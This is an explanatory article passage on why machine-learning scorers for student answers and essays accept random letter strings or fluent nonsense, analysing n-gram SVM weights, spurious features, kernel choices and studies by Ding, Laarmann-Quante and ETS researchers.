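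*Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) explains that, with several classes, the risk covers open space that the classifier assigns to any known class. A classifier that knows only dogs, frogs and birds has no correct label for the raccoon, but a scorer can mark nonsense correctly by giving it zero, so only the open space assigned to passing marks causes trouble. However, the zeros in the training data come from students who tried to answer, and nothing in training ensures that random letters will also get a zero.

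The geometry also differs from the animal example. If every n-gram feature is 0 or 1, the sum has a maximum, which it reaches when an input contains every n-gram with a positive weight and none with a negative one. However, 20,000 such features allow $2^{20{,}000}$ combinations, and question 2 had only 1,278 training answers, so almost every combination is unlike any of them. A short random string has so few known features that it lies not far out in this space but close to the blank answer, where the intercepts have the most influence.

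This limits what a simple cap on the sum can do. Scheirer and colleagues suggest adding a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepts only inputs whose sum falls between two limits. That would reject an input with an extremely high sum, but a real answer could easily have a sum of 0.35. *Collective decision for open set recognition*, a 2018 paper, also points out that the region between the two boundaries is still infinite.

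A real answer might contain several hundred known n-grams whose weights nearly cancel and leave a sum of 0.35. The title string reaches the same sum with only eight n-grams. Once the scorer has added up the weights, it can't distinguish the two. A confidence estimate calculated from the sum would also be the same for both.

Neural networks also lack an "unknown" option unless someone builds one in, so they assign every input to a class they know. Bendale and Boult (2016) make this point in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* about image classifiers that confidently label pictures no person would find meaningful. In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow calls such inputs "rubbish class examples" to distinguish them from real examples that someone has altered slightly. The string "Nswvtnvakgxpm" is a rubbish class example.

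Goodfellow and colleagues discuss radial basis function networks, which respond only to inputs near a point they have learned and by default treat a class as absent, or have low confidence, everywhere else. A scorer of this kind would probably give random letters a zero, but it would probably also reject a correct answer in unfamiliar words, because such networks generalize poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models on related principles, every version that resisted their altered images made many errors on its own training data.

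## Why does training give weight to fragments such as "kg"?

The weight of +0.45 for "kg" in the worked example is invented, but training could easily give this bigram a positive weight. Students who write "kg" in answer to question 2 may be specifying how heavy a weight to use in the plastic-stretching experiment, which earns credit.

Connecticut had used a very similar question a year earlier, about stretching two brands of kitchen wrap. The marking guide in *CAPT Science 2010 Administration* (2010) gives credit for stating the mass of each weight. One answer with full marks includes "the specific mass (in grams)", while another earned its only point with "How much each weight weighs", which has no unit. So good answers are likely to include a unit, but they don't need one to earn the point. Grams also seem more natural than kilograms for weights that hang from a strip of plastic, so "kg"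 may have been fairly rare.

Ding and colleagues don't report how many answers at each mark contain "kg". In the table below, the 168 zeros come from Laarmann-Quante and colleagues, and the rows add up to the real total of 1,278 training answers. All the other numbers are invented.

| Mark | Answers | Answers containing "kg" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 330 | 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 450 | 27 | 6% |
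| 3 | 330 | 33 | 10% |

### From counts to a weight

The classifier that chooses between 0 and 3 points learns only from the 498 answers with those marks. Of these, 66% got 3 points, but among the 35 that contain "kg" the figure is 94%. If "kg" were the only feature, logistic regression without a penalty would give it a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds ratio:

$$w = \ln\frac{33/2}{297/166} \approx 2.2$$

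The real scorer has about 20,000 features that compete to explain the same marks. A linear support vector machine chooses all their weights together, by making this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 + C\sum_j \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_j\, s(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here $s(x_j)$ is the scorer's sum for training answer $j$, and $y_j$ is +1 if a human gave that answer 3 points and −1 if a human gave it 0. The second part measures mistakes. An answer adds nothing to it if the answer's sum is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and adds more the further the sum falls short of that. The first part is regularization, a penalty on large weights that makes the scorer less likely to fit every peculiarity of the training answers. The developer sets $C$ to balance the two parts.

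At the minimum, each weight has a simple form:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \text{ contains } i} \alpha_j\, y_j$$

The number $\alpha_j$ lies between 0 and $C$ and measures how much answer $j$ influences the boundary. It is zero for answers that the scorer classifies correctly and far enough from the boundary. The weight of "kg" is therefore the sum of the $\alpha$ values for the 3-point answers that contain it, minus the sum for the 0-point answers that contain it. If these sums are 0.70 for the 33 3-point answers and 0.25 for the two 0-point answers, the weight is +0.45. The result does not depend on whether "kg" was a unit of mass in those answers or just two neighbouring letters.

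### How 15 features share the credit for one word

The same formula shows how a word's weight is divided among its overlapping n-grams. Suppose students always spell "bamboo" correctly and its fragments occur in no other word. Its 15 features then appear in the same answers, so the formula adds the same terms for each feature, and each gets one fifteenth of the word's total weight.

The penalty on large weights favours this equal division. If a word deserves a credit of 1.5, a single feature needs a weight of 1.5, whose square is 2.25. Fifteen features with weights of 0.1 give the same credit, but their squares add up to 0.15. Because the penalty is smaller when the credit is spread over many fragments, training tends to give the word more total credit than it would through a single whole-word feature.

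The lasso, a common alternative, instead penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1.5 however the credit is divided, so a lasso scorer might put all the weight on "bamboo" and none on "mb", or the reverse.

With equal division, the credit for any input depends on how many of the 15 features it contains:

| Input | Features shared with "bamboo" | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| bamboo | all 15 | 100% |
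| bambboo | 9 | 60% |
| banboo | 4 (ba, bo, oo, boo) | 27% |
| xbamqoo | 4 (ba, am, oo, bam) | 27% |
| mb | 1 | 7% |

The scorer gives the same credit to "banboo", a plausible typing error, as to "xbamqoo", which is gibberish. Both earn credit because every fragment counts by itself.

A fragment gets a larger share of a word's credit when the word is short. Counted in the same way, "constant" has 23 features and "investigation" has 42, so "ns" and "nv" would get only about 4% and 2% of the credit for those words. The unit "kg" has only two features, the bigram and the whole word, so the bigram would get half. If the scorer's n-grams can include the spaces on either side of a word, the bigram's share drops to about a fifth, which is still far more than "mb" gets from "bamboo".

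Real fragments rarely occur in only one word. "Ns" is also in "conclusions" and "answers", so its weight combines evidence from every answer that contains any of these words. A bigram found in several words that are common in good answers can therefore get a larger weight than it would from any one of them. Few English words contain "kg" ("background" is one), so its weight reflects fewer words.

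### What the training answers leave out

A student who wrote "kg" in an answer about stretching plastics almost certainly meant the unit. A rule that rewards the unit and one that rewards any "k" followed by a "g" would therefore give nearly the same result on every training answer. Comparing the scorer's marks with human marks wouldn't show which rule it had learned.

This is a general problem in machine learning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the training program finds. In their main example, an image classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts tends to label a cow on sand as a camel.

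Photographs of cows in deserts would correct that mistake. Similarly, the scorer would need training answers in which "kg" occurs without meaning anything, but no student had submitted random letters. Suppose a developer added 1,000 random strings of 250 characters to the training answers and marked them all zero. About 290 would contain "kg" by chance. With the invented counts above, 25% of the answers marked zero would then contain the bigram, compared with 10% of the answers with 3 points. The bigram would become a sign of a bad answer. The whole word "kg" almost never arises by chance, so it would remain a sign of a good answer.

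Collecting more student answers wouldn't have the same effect. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this with a simple model of biased data. Suppose that a feature says nothing about the label, but that the people who assemble the data throw out a share $r$ of the examples that have both the feature and a negative label. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share of positive labels is:

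$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, two thirds of these examples are positive instead of half, however many examples people collect. Similarly, ten times as many sincere answers to question 2 would contain about ten times as many uses of "kg" as a unit, but still no gibberish.

### What selection by frequency does

Ding and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent character n-grams, regardless of how they related to the marks. A fragment occurs at least as often as any longer n-gram that contains it, so "mb" never ranks below "bamb". Selecting n-grams by frequency therefore favours short fragments, which random strings are most likely to match. It also tends to drop pairs such as "gx" and "wv", which are very rare in English and could have helped to identify gibberish, but keeping them would have made little difference because students almost never typed them and the classifier could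 not have learned much about them.

Gardner and colleagues propose a test that considers both how often a feature occurs and how strongly it goes with a label:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples with the feature, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative. They set $p_0$ as if all labels were equally common. Some marks are more common than others, so the overall share of answers with 3 points is a better choice here. For "kg" in the invented table, $n$ is 35, $\hat{p}$ is 0.94 and $p_0$ is 0.66, so $z$ is 3.5.

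That would be strong evidence if "kg" were the only feature tested, but some of 20,000 features will look informative by luck. Under the strict correction that Gardner and colleagues use, the threshold would be about 4.9, so "kg" would fail. The support vector machine applies no such threshold and would give it a weight anyway. With 10,000 character n-grams and only 1,278 answers, some of the scorer's weights probably reflect coincidences in the training set.

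### Beginnings, middles and ends of words

An n-gram without spaces also doesn't record which part of a word it came from. In student answers, "ns" occurs in the middle of "constant" or at the end of "conclusions", "nv" occurs in the middle of "investigation", and "kg" is a word of its own or follows a number. The string "nswvtnvakgxpm" starts with "ns", which ordinary English words don't do, and has both "nv" and "kg" in the middle.

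If the scorer had separate features for beginnings, middles, ends and whole words, only "nv" would still match. All nine fragments that the misspelling "bambboo" shares with "bamboo" would still match, because each is in the same part of the word in both spellings. Separate features could therefore make a scorer more selective without making it less tolerant of that kind of error, but Ding and colleagues didn't try them. The benefit would be limited because random strings contain few spaces, so most of their fragments would count as middles and could still match the middles of real words.

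### Is "kg" a spurious feature?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, for example because it arose by chance or because a third factor affects both variables. Thorough students may be more likely both to name units and to suggest good improvements. But only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang reviewed use a causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation counts as spurious if it fails on new data, in 104 if it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 if it is harmful, and in 53 if a human wouldn't use it (some papers use several criteria). The correlation between "kg" and correct answers probably holds on new student answers but fails on random strings, so whether it is spurious by the most common criterion depends on which new data the classifier is tested on.

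Ding and colleagues call "kg" predictive but non-robust. They take the idea from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who studied image classifiers. Their definitions use a feature $f$ that has been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and labels $y$ of +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

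It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an opponent has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\Bigr] \geq \gamma > 0$$

On the invented counts, "kg" is useful with a $\rho$ of about 0.15. It isn't robust, because an opponent could add the two letters to every bad answer and delete them from every good one. Ilyas and colleagues point out that ordinary training makes "no distinction" between robust and non-robust features and uses whatever predicts the label.

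Their main experiment shows that non-robust features can carry real information. They altered images imperceptibly until a standard classifier put them in a wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class and trained a new classifier on the results. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so it must have learned something useful from the imperceptible patterns.

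The definition is harder to apply to written answers than to images. The limit on the size of a change to an image ensures that a dog still looks like a dog. Text has no such natural limit, since adding "use the same weight each time" to a bad answer could rightly earn it a point. Calling "kg" non-robust therefore requires first deciding which changes to an answer shouldn't affect its mark, and that depends on knowing what a good answer is.

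Later work disagrees about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small, predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Word fragments fit this description well, since "bam" is part of "bamboo" roughly as a nose is part of a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are useful in a deeper sense. If they were, one would expect a model to learn good general representations from them alone. "Kg" would probably do badly on a similar test, since it would not help with a question about pandas.

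*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some successful attacks don't use non-robust features. It calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of model weights. Both explanations may apply to question 2. The title string fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because it contains three bigrams that plausibly come from good answers. The many accepted strings without those bigrams look more like bugs. The scorer of Laarmann-Quante and colleagues rejected nearly all such nonsense, which also suggests that the fault didn't lie entirely in the student answers. However, they used different software and didn't draw all letters with equal probability.

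### Should any single feature be informative?

Gardner and colleagues take the much stricter view that, in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but the word can also be negated or sarcastic. By this standard, if the bigram "kg", the word "kg" or the word "constant" predicts the mark on its own, that correlation is spurious. An answer could contain the right unit and still be wrong, for example by saying that the mass in kg doesn't matter.

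They concede that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. It becomes misleading when people take accurate sorting as evidence that a machine understands reviews. Schools have some reason to care about both accuracy and understanding, because some students will look for easy marks.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that hardly any real data could meet this criterion. In his toy grammar for restaurant reviews, several probabilities must be perfectly balanced to keep any part of a sentence from predicting the sentiment by itself. One of these is how often positive and negative reviews use negation. A larger grammar would need even more balances. Because nearly every feature fails the criterion, it doesn't help anyone decide which ones are dangerous.

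He also proposes asking whether the correct label would change if someone changed only the feature. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can make it negative. The correlation with "pizza" is more worrying because the next group of reviewers may prefer a different food.

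The result for "kg" depends on what one changes. If a student proposes hanging 2 kg from every sample, changing "kg" to "lb" shouldn't affect the mark. Deleting "2 kg" might, because the student would no longer be stating the mass. Naming a mass is therefore causally connected to the mark, while the letters "kg" are only a common sign that a student has named one. Eisenstein also remarks in a footnote that the strict criterion seems more intuitive for smaller units of language than for larger ones. It is easier to accept that no letter pair should earn credit than that no word should.

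Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide spurious features into two groups using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label changes when the feature is replaced with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it produces the label. The title "Titanic" in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but never sufficient, so a model has to use it together with other words.

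Like "Titanic", "kg" is neither necessary nor sufficient, since "lb" would usually do just as well and adding "kg" to a bad answer doesn't make it good. A phrase such as "same weight" is closer to "not", because the mark may depend on it but also depends on what the student says about it. The distinction matters because a developer who tried to remove everything "spurious" from a scorer could lose features that it needs. Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

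*Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spurious if it is predictive but not causally necessary, which would include "kg". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that a closely related term, "shortcut feature", still has no unified formal definition. Training keeps spurious features partly because relying on them can improve performance on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that this improvement is possible for a type of linear model.

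Some of the newest work tries to find the features that affect a particular model. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes that correlate with a label in the training data, then tests which of them the model relies on, since many may not affect its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) applies a similar audit to a linear classifier that predicts the outcomes of British employment tribunals from word trigrams. The paper identified 200 trigrams, 4% of all features, that revealed the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". Reviewers judged the trigrams without seeing their weights or the outcomes of the cases.

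A similar audit of the scorer for question 2 would probably flag "ns" and "nv" as meaningless. It could easily miss "kg", because the bigram looks exactly like the unit on a list of features.

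## Why do some questions accept almost everything, and why do accuracy tests miss it?

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues repeated the experiment with nonsense answers on a larger scale, in English, German, French and Spanish. They used questions 1, 2 and 10 from the 2012 competition and trained scorers on six sets of answers to each. One set held all the original student answers, and another held a random sample of 300 of them. The other four came from crowd workers, one set per language, with between 187 and 393 answers per question. The smaller student sample makes it possible to compare students with crowd workers using roughly equal numbers of answers.

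This gave 18 scorers, all support vector machines with the same kinds of features as the n-gram scorer of Ding and colleagues. The researchers tested them on 468,000 generated adversarial answers. As in 2020, many were random pieces of one to five characters or words, taken either from the real answers or from general text (called "generic" nonsense below). The researchers also strung together words from the question, and they inserted random adjectives or adverbs into real answers that had earned zero points, producing phrases like "the experimental christian design".

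### A scorer that passed everything

Trained on 300 student answers each, the scorers for questions 2 and 10 accepted all 10,000 generic nonsense answers, while the scorer for question 1 rejected them all.

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues first checked whether the nonsense strings themselves were the problem. The scorer trained on answers from English-speaking crowd workers rejected almost all the strings made from the 300 answers to question 2. They then gave the three 300-answer scorers nonsense made from German, French and Spanish text. The scorer for question 1 again rejected nearly everything, and the other two accepted nearly everything, though they were trained only on English.

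These scorers differ in their default mark, which is the mark they give to input containing little or nothing they recognise. The default was zero for question 1 and at least one point for the other two. When the default is a passing mark, a string doesn't need "kg" or any other helpful fragment to pass. It fails only if it contains enough fragments that count against it, which random text seldom does. A passing default would produce a very high acceptance rate like the one in the 2020 study, where many of the accepted strings lacked "ns", "nv" and "kg".

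The researchers suggest that the two scorers were trained on too few wrong answers. Only 43 of the 300 answers to question 2 (14%) and 51 of the 300 to question 10 (17%) received zero points, so the scorers may have "failed to learn to detect incorrect answers at all".

A small calculation shows how a shortage of zeros can push the default towards a pass. If the other 257 answers to question 2 were spread evenly over the three passing marks, the classifier that chooses between 0 and 1 point would learn from 43 zeros and about 86 ones. Suppose the features were useless, so that training could adjust only the intercept $b$. The part of the training formula that measures mistakes would then be:

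$$86\max(0,\,1-b) + 43\max(0,\,1+b)$$

This comes to 172 if $b$ is −1 and to 86 if $b$ is +1, which is the minimum. The classifier would therefore give every answer 1 point. It would do the same if the ones outnumbered the zeros by a single answer, because it does not assign marks in proportion to how often they occur. Real features carry information, but the less they help, the more the classifier favours the more common mark.

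### Why agreement with human markers doesn't reveal the fault

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues measured agreement by ten-fold cross-validation, in which a program trains on nine tenths of the answers and marks the remaining tenth, repeating until every answer is marked. On question 2, the 300-answer scorer that accepted all generic nonsense had a QWK of 0.35. The scorer trained on answers from English-speaking crowd workers rejected all of the same nonsense but had a QWK of only 0.15. The researchers report that 59% of those workers' answers received a zero, but the counts they list, 176 of 328, give 54%.

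Both of these values are poor, and a careful developer would use neither scorer. Question 10 gives a cleaner comparison because the same two kinds of scorer both had a QWK of 0.56 there. When they marked the same 5,000 answers made of generic words, one rejected none and the other rejected 66%.

A scorer can have a very high QWK even if it never gives a zero. Suppose 300 answers include 43 zeros, as in the small sample for question 2, along with 77 ones, 105 twos and 75 threes. A scorer gives each of the 43 zeros one point and marks every other answer correctly. Each mistake is one point, so the observed disagreement is 43. The disagreement expected by chance is about 493, so QWK is 1 − 43/493, or 0.91. That would be higher than the QWK of any of the 18 scorers in the study.

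Zeros are rare in such a sample, and a one-point error lowers QWK only slightly. The sample also contains no gibberish, because its answers are sincere. Counting how many of the answers humans marked zero also got a zero from the imaginary scorer would expose its flaw immediately, but QWK combines those answers with all the others.

A high QWK doesn't guarantee that a scorer will reject nonsense made from familiar words either. The Spanish scorer for question 1 reached 0.72, the second-highest value in the study. It rejected about 95% of generic word nonsense, so its default mark was probably zero. But it accepted between 68% and 75% of the nonsense made from words in real answers. It also accepted about 40% of the nonsense made from words in the question, and gave almost all of those answers full marks.

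### How much does the shortage of zeros explain?

The table compares the share of training answers scored zero with the share of generic word nonsense that each scorer rejected, averaged over the five word-sequence lengths.

| Training answers | Question 1: zeros / rejected | Question 2: zeros / rejected | Question 10: zeros / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All student answers | 23% / 100% | 13% / 100% | 18% / 16% |
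| 300 student answers | 23% / 100% | 14% / 0% | 17% / 0% |
| Crowd workers, English | 59% / 100% | 59% / 100% | 38% / 66% |
| Crowd workers, German | 50% / 100% | 32% / 90% | 40% / 81% |
| Crowd workers, French | 46% / 100% | 41% / 100% | 33% / 90% |
| Crowd workers, Spanish | 25% / 95% | 28% / 94% | 19% / 15% |

Five scorers were trained on sets in which fewer than 20% of the answers had scored zero, and four of those five rejected 16% or less. The other 13 scorers all rejected at least 66%. This pattern supports the researchers' explanation and is stronger than their discussion suggests.

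The exception is the scorer trained on all student answers to question 2. It had the smallest share of zeros in the study, 13%, yet rejected practically all generic nonsense. The number of zeros may matter as well as the share, and this scorer had 168 to learn from instead of 43. In the training formula, the penalty on large weights does not depend on the number of answers, while the loss from mistakes adds up over all of them. If a classifier gives every answer a sum of +1, each zero adds 2 to the loss, so 43 zeros add 86 and 168 add 336. Suppose that weights good enough to recognise all the wrong answers carry a penalty of 150. Training would then leave the mistakes uncorrected in the small sample but correct them in the large one.

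That argument fails for question 10. The scorer trained on all student answers had 290 zeros there, more than on question 2, and rejected only 16% of generic word nonsense. The German scorer also did worse on question 10 than on question 2, although it had a higher share of zeros there (40% against 32%). None of the six scorers for question 10 rejected even half of the nonsense made of word sequences from the question itself. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues found nothing striking about the question's distribution of marks, the length of its answers or the variety of their vocabulary, and did not explain its weakness.

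By contrast, all three English scorers for question 10 rejected more than 99% of the nonsense made from real answers, whether it was built from words or characters. This reverses the usual finding that scorers accept more nonsense when it uses familiar vocabulary. Stray spaces in the original student answers can't fully explain this, because the scorer trained on answers from English-speaking crowd workers gave the same result.

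The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the 300-answer scorer for question 10 never learned to give a zero. It rejected practically all the nonsense made from student answers. Yet it accepted all 2,000 answers that the researchers made by inserting adjectives or adverbs into the 51 zero-point answers in its own training sample. It apparently classified scrambled student language as wrong, but not altered versions of the wrong answers it had trained on.

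The study lacks a useful baseline for such altered answers. The scorer trained on all student answers to question 2 rejected 45% of the wrong answers with added adjectives and 54% of those with added adverbs. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues take this as evidence that the insertions cause the scorer to accept wrong answers, but they don't report how many of the same answers it accepted before the insertions. It may have accepted some of them even without the added words.

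Answer length may be part of the problem with question 10. The 300-answer scorer accepted every list of six or seven nouns from the question, but the other five scorers rejected nearly all of them. The scorer trained on all student answers rejected 99.8% of these lists, but only 20% to 27% of word sequences from the same text that were about as long as real answers. The researchers say length may have influenced the results for both the noun lists and the inserted words. However, they aimed for the same range of lengths when they made nonsense from student answers, and the scorer rejected nearly all of it.

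### Why did the two studies disagree on question 2?

The 2020 scorer accepted more than 90% of random character strings on question 2. The 2024 scorer probably learned from the same 1,278 student answers, since 168 zeros are 13% of that number. It rejected all 1,000 strings of single characters from general text and all but one of the 1,000 from student answers. Even with five-character pieces of student answers, it rejected 94%. (The captions of the paper's two charts for character strings appear to be swapped, but its table of exact rates agrees with the titles inside the charts.)

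Ding and colleagues (2020) drew every letter with equal probability, while Laarmann-Quante and colleagues (2024) drew common characters more often, kept punctuation and broke the strings into "words" of realistic length. The letter "k" is fairly rare in English, so "kg" would come up less often in the 2024 strings. But those strings should also contain more common letter pairs, which are more likely to be among a scorer's features. If many small positive weights caused the high acceptance rate in 2020, the 2024 strings should have contained even more pairs with such weights. The difference in sampling could therefore explain why fewer strings got top marks in 2024, but it doesn't obviously explain why almost none got even one point.

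A difference in the software looks more important. Weka's default kernel is linear. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues used scikit-learn, a free machine learning library for the Python language, and write only that they kept the "default kernel". According to scikit-learn's *SVC*, the documentation for its general support vector classifier, that default is a radial kernel:

$$K(x, x') = \exp\bigl(-\gamma\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2\bigr)$$

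The similarity of two answers is 1 if their feature values are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate controlled by $\gamma$. The library also offers a separate linear classifier, and the paper doesn't name the one it used, so a radial kernel is likely but not certain.

scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the library's user guide, gives the sum that decides between two marks:

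$$s(x) = \sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,K(x_i, x) + b$$

As before, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the mark of training answer $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the influence of that answer. For an input very far from all the training answers, every similarity is close to 0 and only the intercept $b$ remains, so all such inputs get the same mark. A radial kernel doesn't ensure that this mark is zero, because the mark depends on the intercepts.

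The same thing happens when a string is equally similar to every training answer, even if it is close to them. Training requires the values $y_i \alpha_i$ to add up to 0, so if the similarity to each answer is $k$, the first part of the sum is $k \sum_i y_i \alpha_i = 0$, and only $b$ is left.

This second case is more relevant under the library's default settings, which set $\gamma$ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of all feature values. If the values are 0 or 1 and mostly 0, $\gamma$ is roughly 1 divided by the average number of known n-grams in an answer. A blank answer then has a similarity of about $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, to an average training answer, which is far from negligible.

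Most nonsense won't be exactly equally similar to everything, and the two kernels can then lead to opposite results. In this invented example, a random string contains 150 known n-grams, and the length feature has no effect.

| | Short wrong answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known n-grams in the answer | 300 | 700 |
| N-grams shared with the string | 70 | 130 |
| Similarity, linear kernel | 70 | 130 |
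| Squared distance from the string | 310 | 590 |
| Similarity, radial kernel | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The linear kernel counts only the n-grams that two texts share. A long answer contains more n-grams, so it shares more with a random string by chance. The radial kernel also counts the n-grams that appear in only one of the texts, which makes a long answer more distant from the string. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues note that wrong answers were shorter on average in every data set. Random strings could therefore resemble correct answers under a linear kernel and wrong ones under a radial kernel, even with the same training answers. The actual marks would also depend on the $\alpha$ values, which neither study published.

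The altered student answers are some indirect evidence that the 2024 scorer was radial. With 20,000 features, a flat boundary can usually separate 1,278 answers completely, so a linear scorer would tend to give zeros to the wrong answers it had trained on. Adding one adverb to each sentence of an answer changes only a small share of its n-grams. Yet the scorer for question 2 accepted nearly half of the wrong answers with added adverbs, which suggests that it had a smoother boundary, with many of the wrong answers it had trained on already on the passing side.

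Two smaller differences between the programs could also matter. When several marks tie for the most votes, scikit-learn's classifier returns the first by default, which favours zero. The library also leaves developers to put features on a common scale, which its user guide strongly recommends. If the 2024 scorer used a raw word count for answer length, a difference of 35 words would add 35², or 1,225, to the squared distance, more than all the n-grams contribute in the table. The scorer would then depend heavily on length, which would fit its rejection of short noun lists.

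One could test the kernel explanation by training the scorer with each kernel on the same student answers, then submitting the random strings from both studies. Both groups published their adversarial answers, but Laarmann-Quante and colleagues don't report this comparison.

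## Do essay scorers reward meaningless words in the same way?

The content scorers described so far can give credit for "kg" even when the two letters appear by chance in a random string. Essay scorers tend to fail differently. They can give high marks to grammatical but meaningless sentences made of real words, because they reward length, rare vocabulary and correct grammar regardless of meaning. A scorer that rewards this kind of nonsense may well reject random letters.

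### What essay scorers measure

Ellis Page, the pioneer of automated essay scoring, called a quality that teachers care about, such as apt word choice, a "trin" and the countable feature that stands in for it a "prox". For example, a program that can't judge whether a word is apt can instead count the words that aren't on a list of common ones. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) argues that the field has hardly moved on from this approach. It compares a prox to a home library, whose owner has probably read a lot, though an interior decorator may have bought the books for show.

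Much of the evidence concerns e-rater, the essay scorer of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists nine scoring features for the 2014 version and three more for the 2016 version.

| What e-rater measures | Features |
|---|---|
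| Errors | Grammar, usage, mechanics |
| Amount and layout of text | Development, organization |
| Word choice | Rarity of words, length of words, usual word combinations and prepositions |
| Sentences | Variety of structure |
| Added by 2016 | Overall grammaticality, discourse coherence, use of source material |

E-rater combines the features in a linear regression. This is the same kind of sum as in a linear content scorer, but it has about a dozen terms instead of 20,000, and it gives the predicted mark directly instead of being used to choose between two marks.

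None of the nine older features measures whether the sentences are true, relevant or even meaningful. Perelman writes that e-rater calculates two of them, development and organization, from the number of paragraphs and their average length. The topic doesn't have to matter much either. *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE®*, a 2014 ETS summary of tests on more than 750,000 essays, describes a model that uses the same weights for every question and leaves out the two features for topic vocabulary. ETS preferred this type of model for the GRE because it was easier to introduce and maintain.

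A simplified example with invented numbers shows why random letters and fluent nonsense can get marks at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose a scorer starts from an average mark of 3.5 out of 6 and adjusts it according to how many standard deviations an essay is from the average on each feature.

| Feature | Weight | Fluent nonsense: value / effect | Random letters: value / effect |
|---|---|---|---|
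| Length and paragraphs | +0.5 | +1 / +0.5 | +1 / +0.5 |
| Rare words | +0.2 | +4 / +0.8 | +4 / +0.8 |
| Long words | +0.1 | +3 / +0.3 | +3 / +0.3 |
| Freedom from errors | +0.4 | +0.5 / +0.2 | −15 / −6.0 |
| Mark | | 5.3 | −0.9 |

Even with the full credit the table gives them for long, rare words, the random letters fail because a spelling checker counts nearly every "word" as a mistake. Content scorers lack this protection because they have to tolerate misspellings.

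The evidence on how e-rater treats random letters is indirect. The GRE's rules give a zero to an essay that "consists of only keystroke characters", according to a notice that Perelman quotes on his web page *BABEL Generator*. ETS also attaches warning flags to e-rater for problems including repetition, unsuitable length and an excessive number of problems overall. *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine* reports that these flags caught 96% of the zero-mark essays on one of the two GRE tasks and 93% on the other. But off-topic and foreign-language essays also get zeros, and the summary doesn't count random keystrokes separately. An essay scorer that used letter fragments and ignored errors could still be as easy to fool as a content scorer.

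### Inviting experts to fool e-rater

ETS looked early for weaknesses in its essay scorer, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts on writing, language technology and related fields wrote essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low. Human experts then scored the same essays for comparison.

According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, the experts found it easier to get a mark that was too high than one that was too low. Repeating paragraphs over and over was enough to fool the e-rater of the time. Sophisticated vocabulary, varied sentence structure and phrases that signal an argument also worked. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Stumping e-rater*, a short later version of the report, that ETS then added flags for such essays.

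One would expect this asymmetry when a score is a sum of proxies. A writer who wants a higher mark can add more of whatever the program counts. A good essay gets too low a mark only if it is short, plain or full of apparent errors, and human markers may not like such an essay much either. Short masterpieces are an exception. Perelman recalls that Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scorers and got only 2s and 3s.

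### How much does a trick raise the mark?

Experts' essays show that a trick can work, but not how much it would help an ordinary student. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a way to measure this, and tried it on short answers, not essays. Software applies the same trick to a large set of real answers, and the scorer marks each one before and after. In a related ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, describe a measure for essays that comes to:

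$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\text{Score}(T(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\bigr]$$

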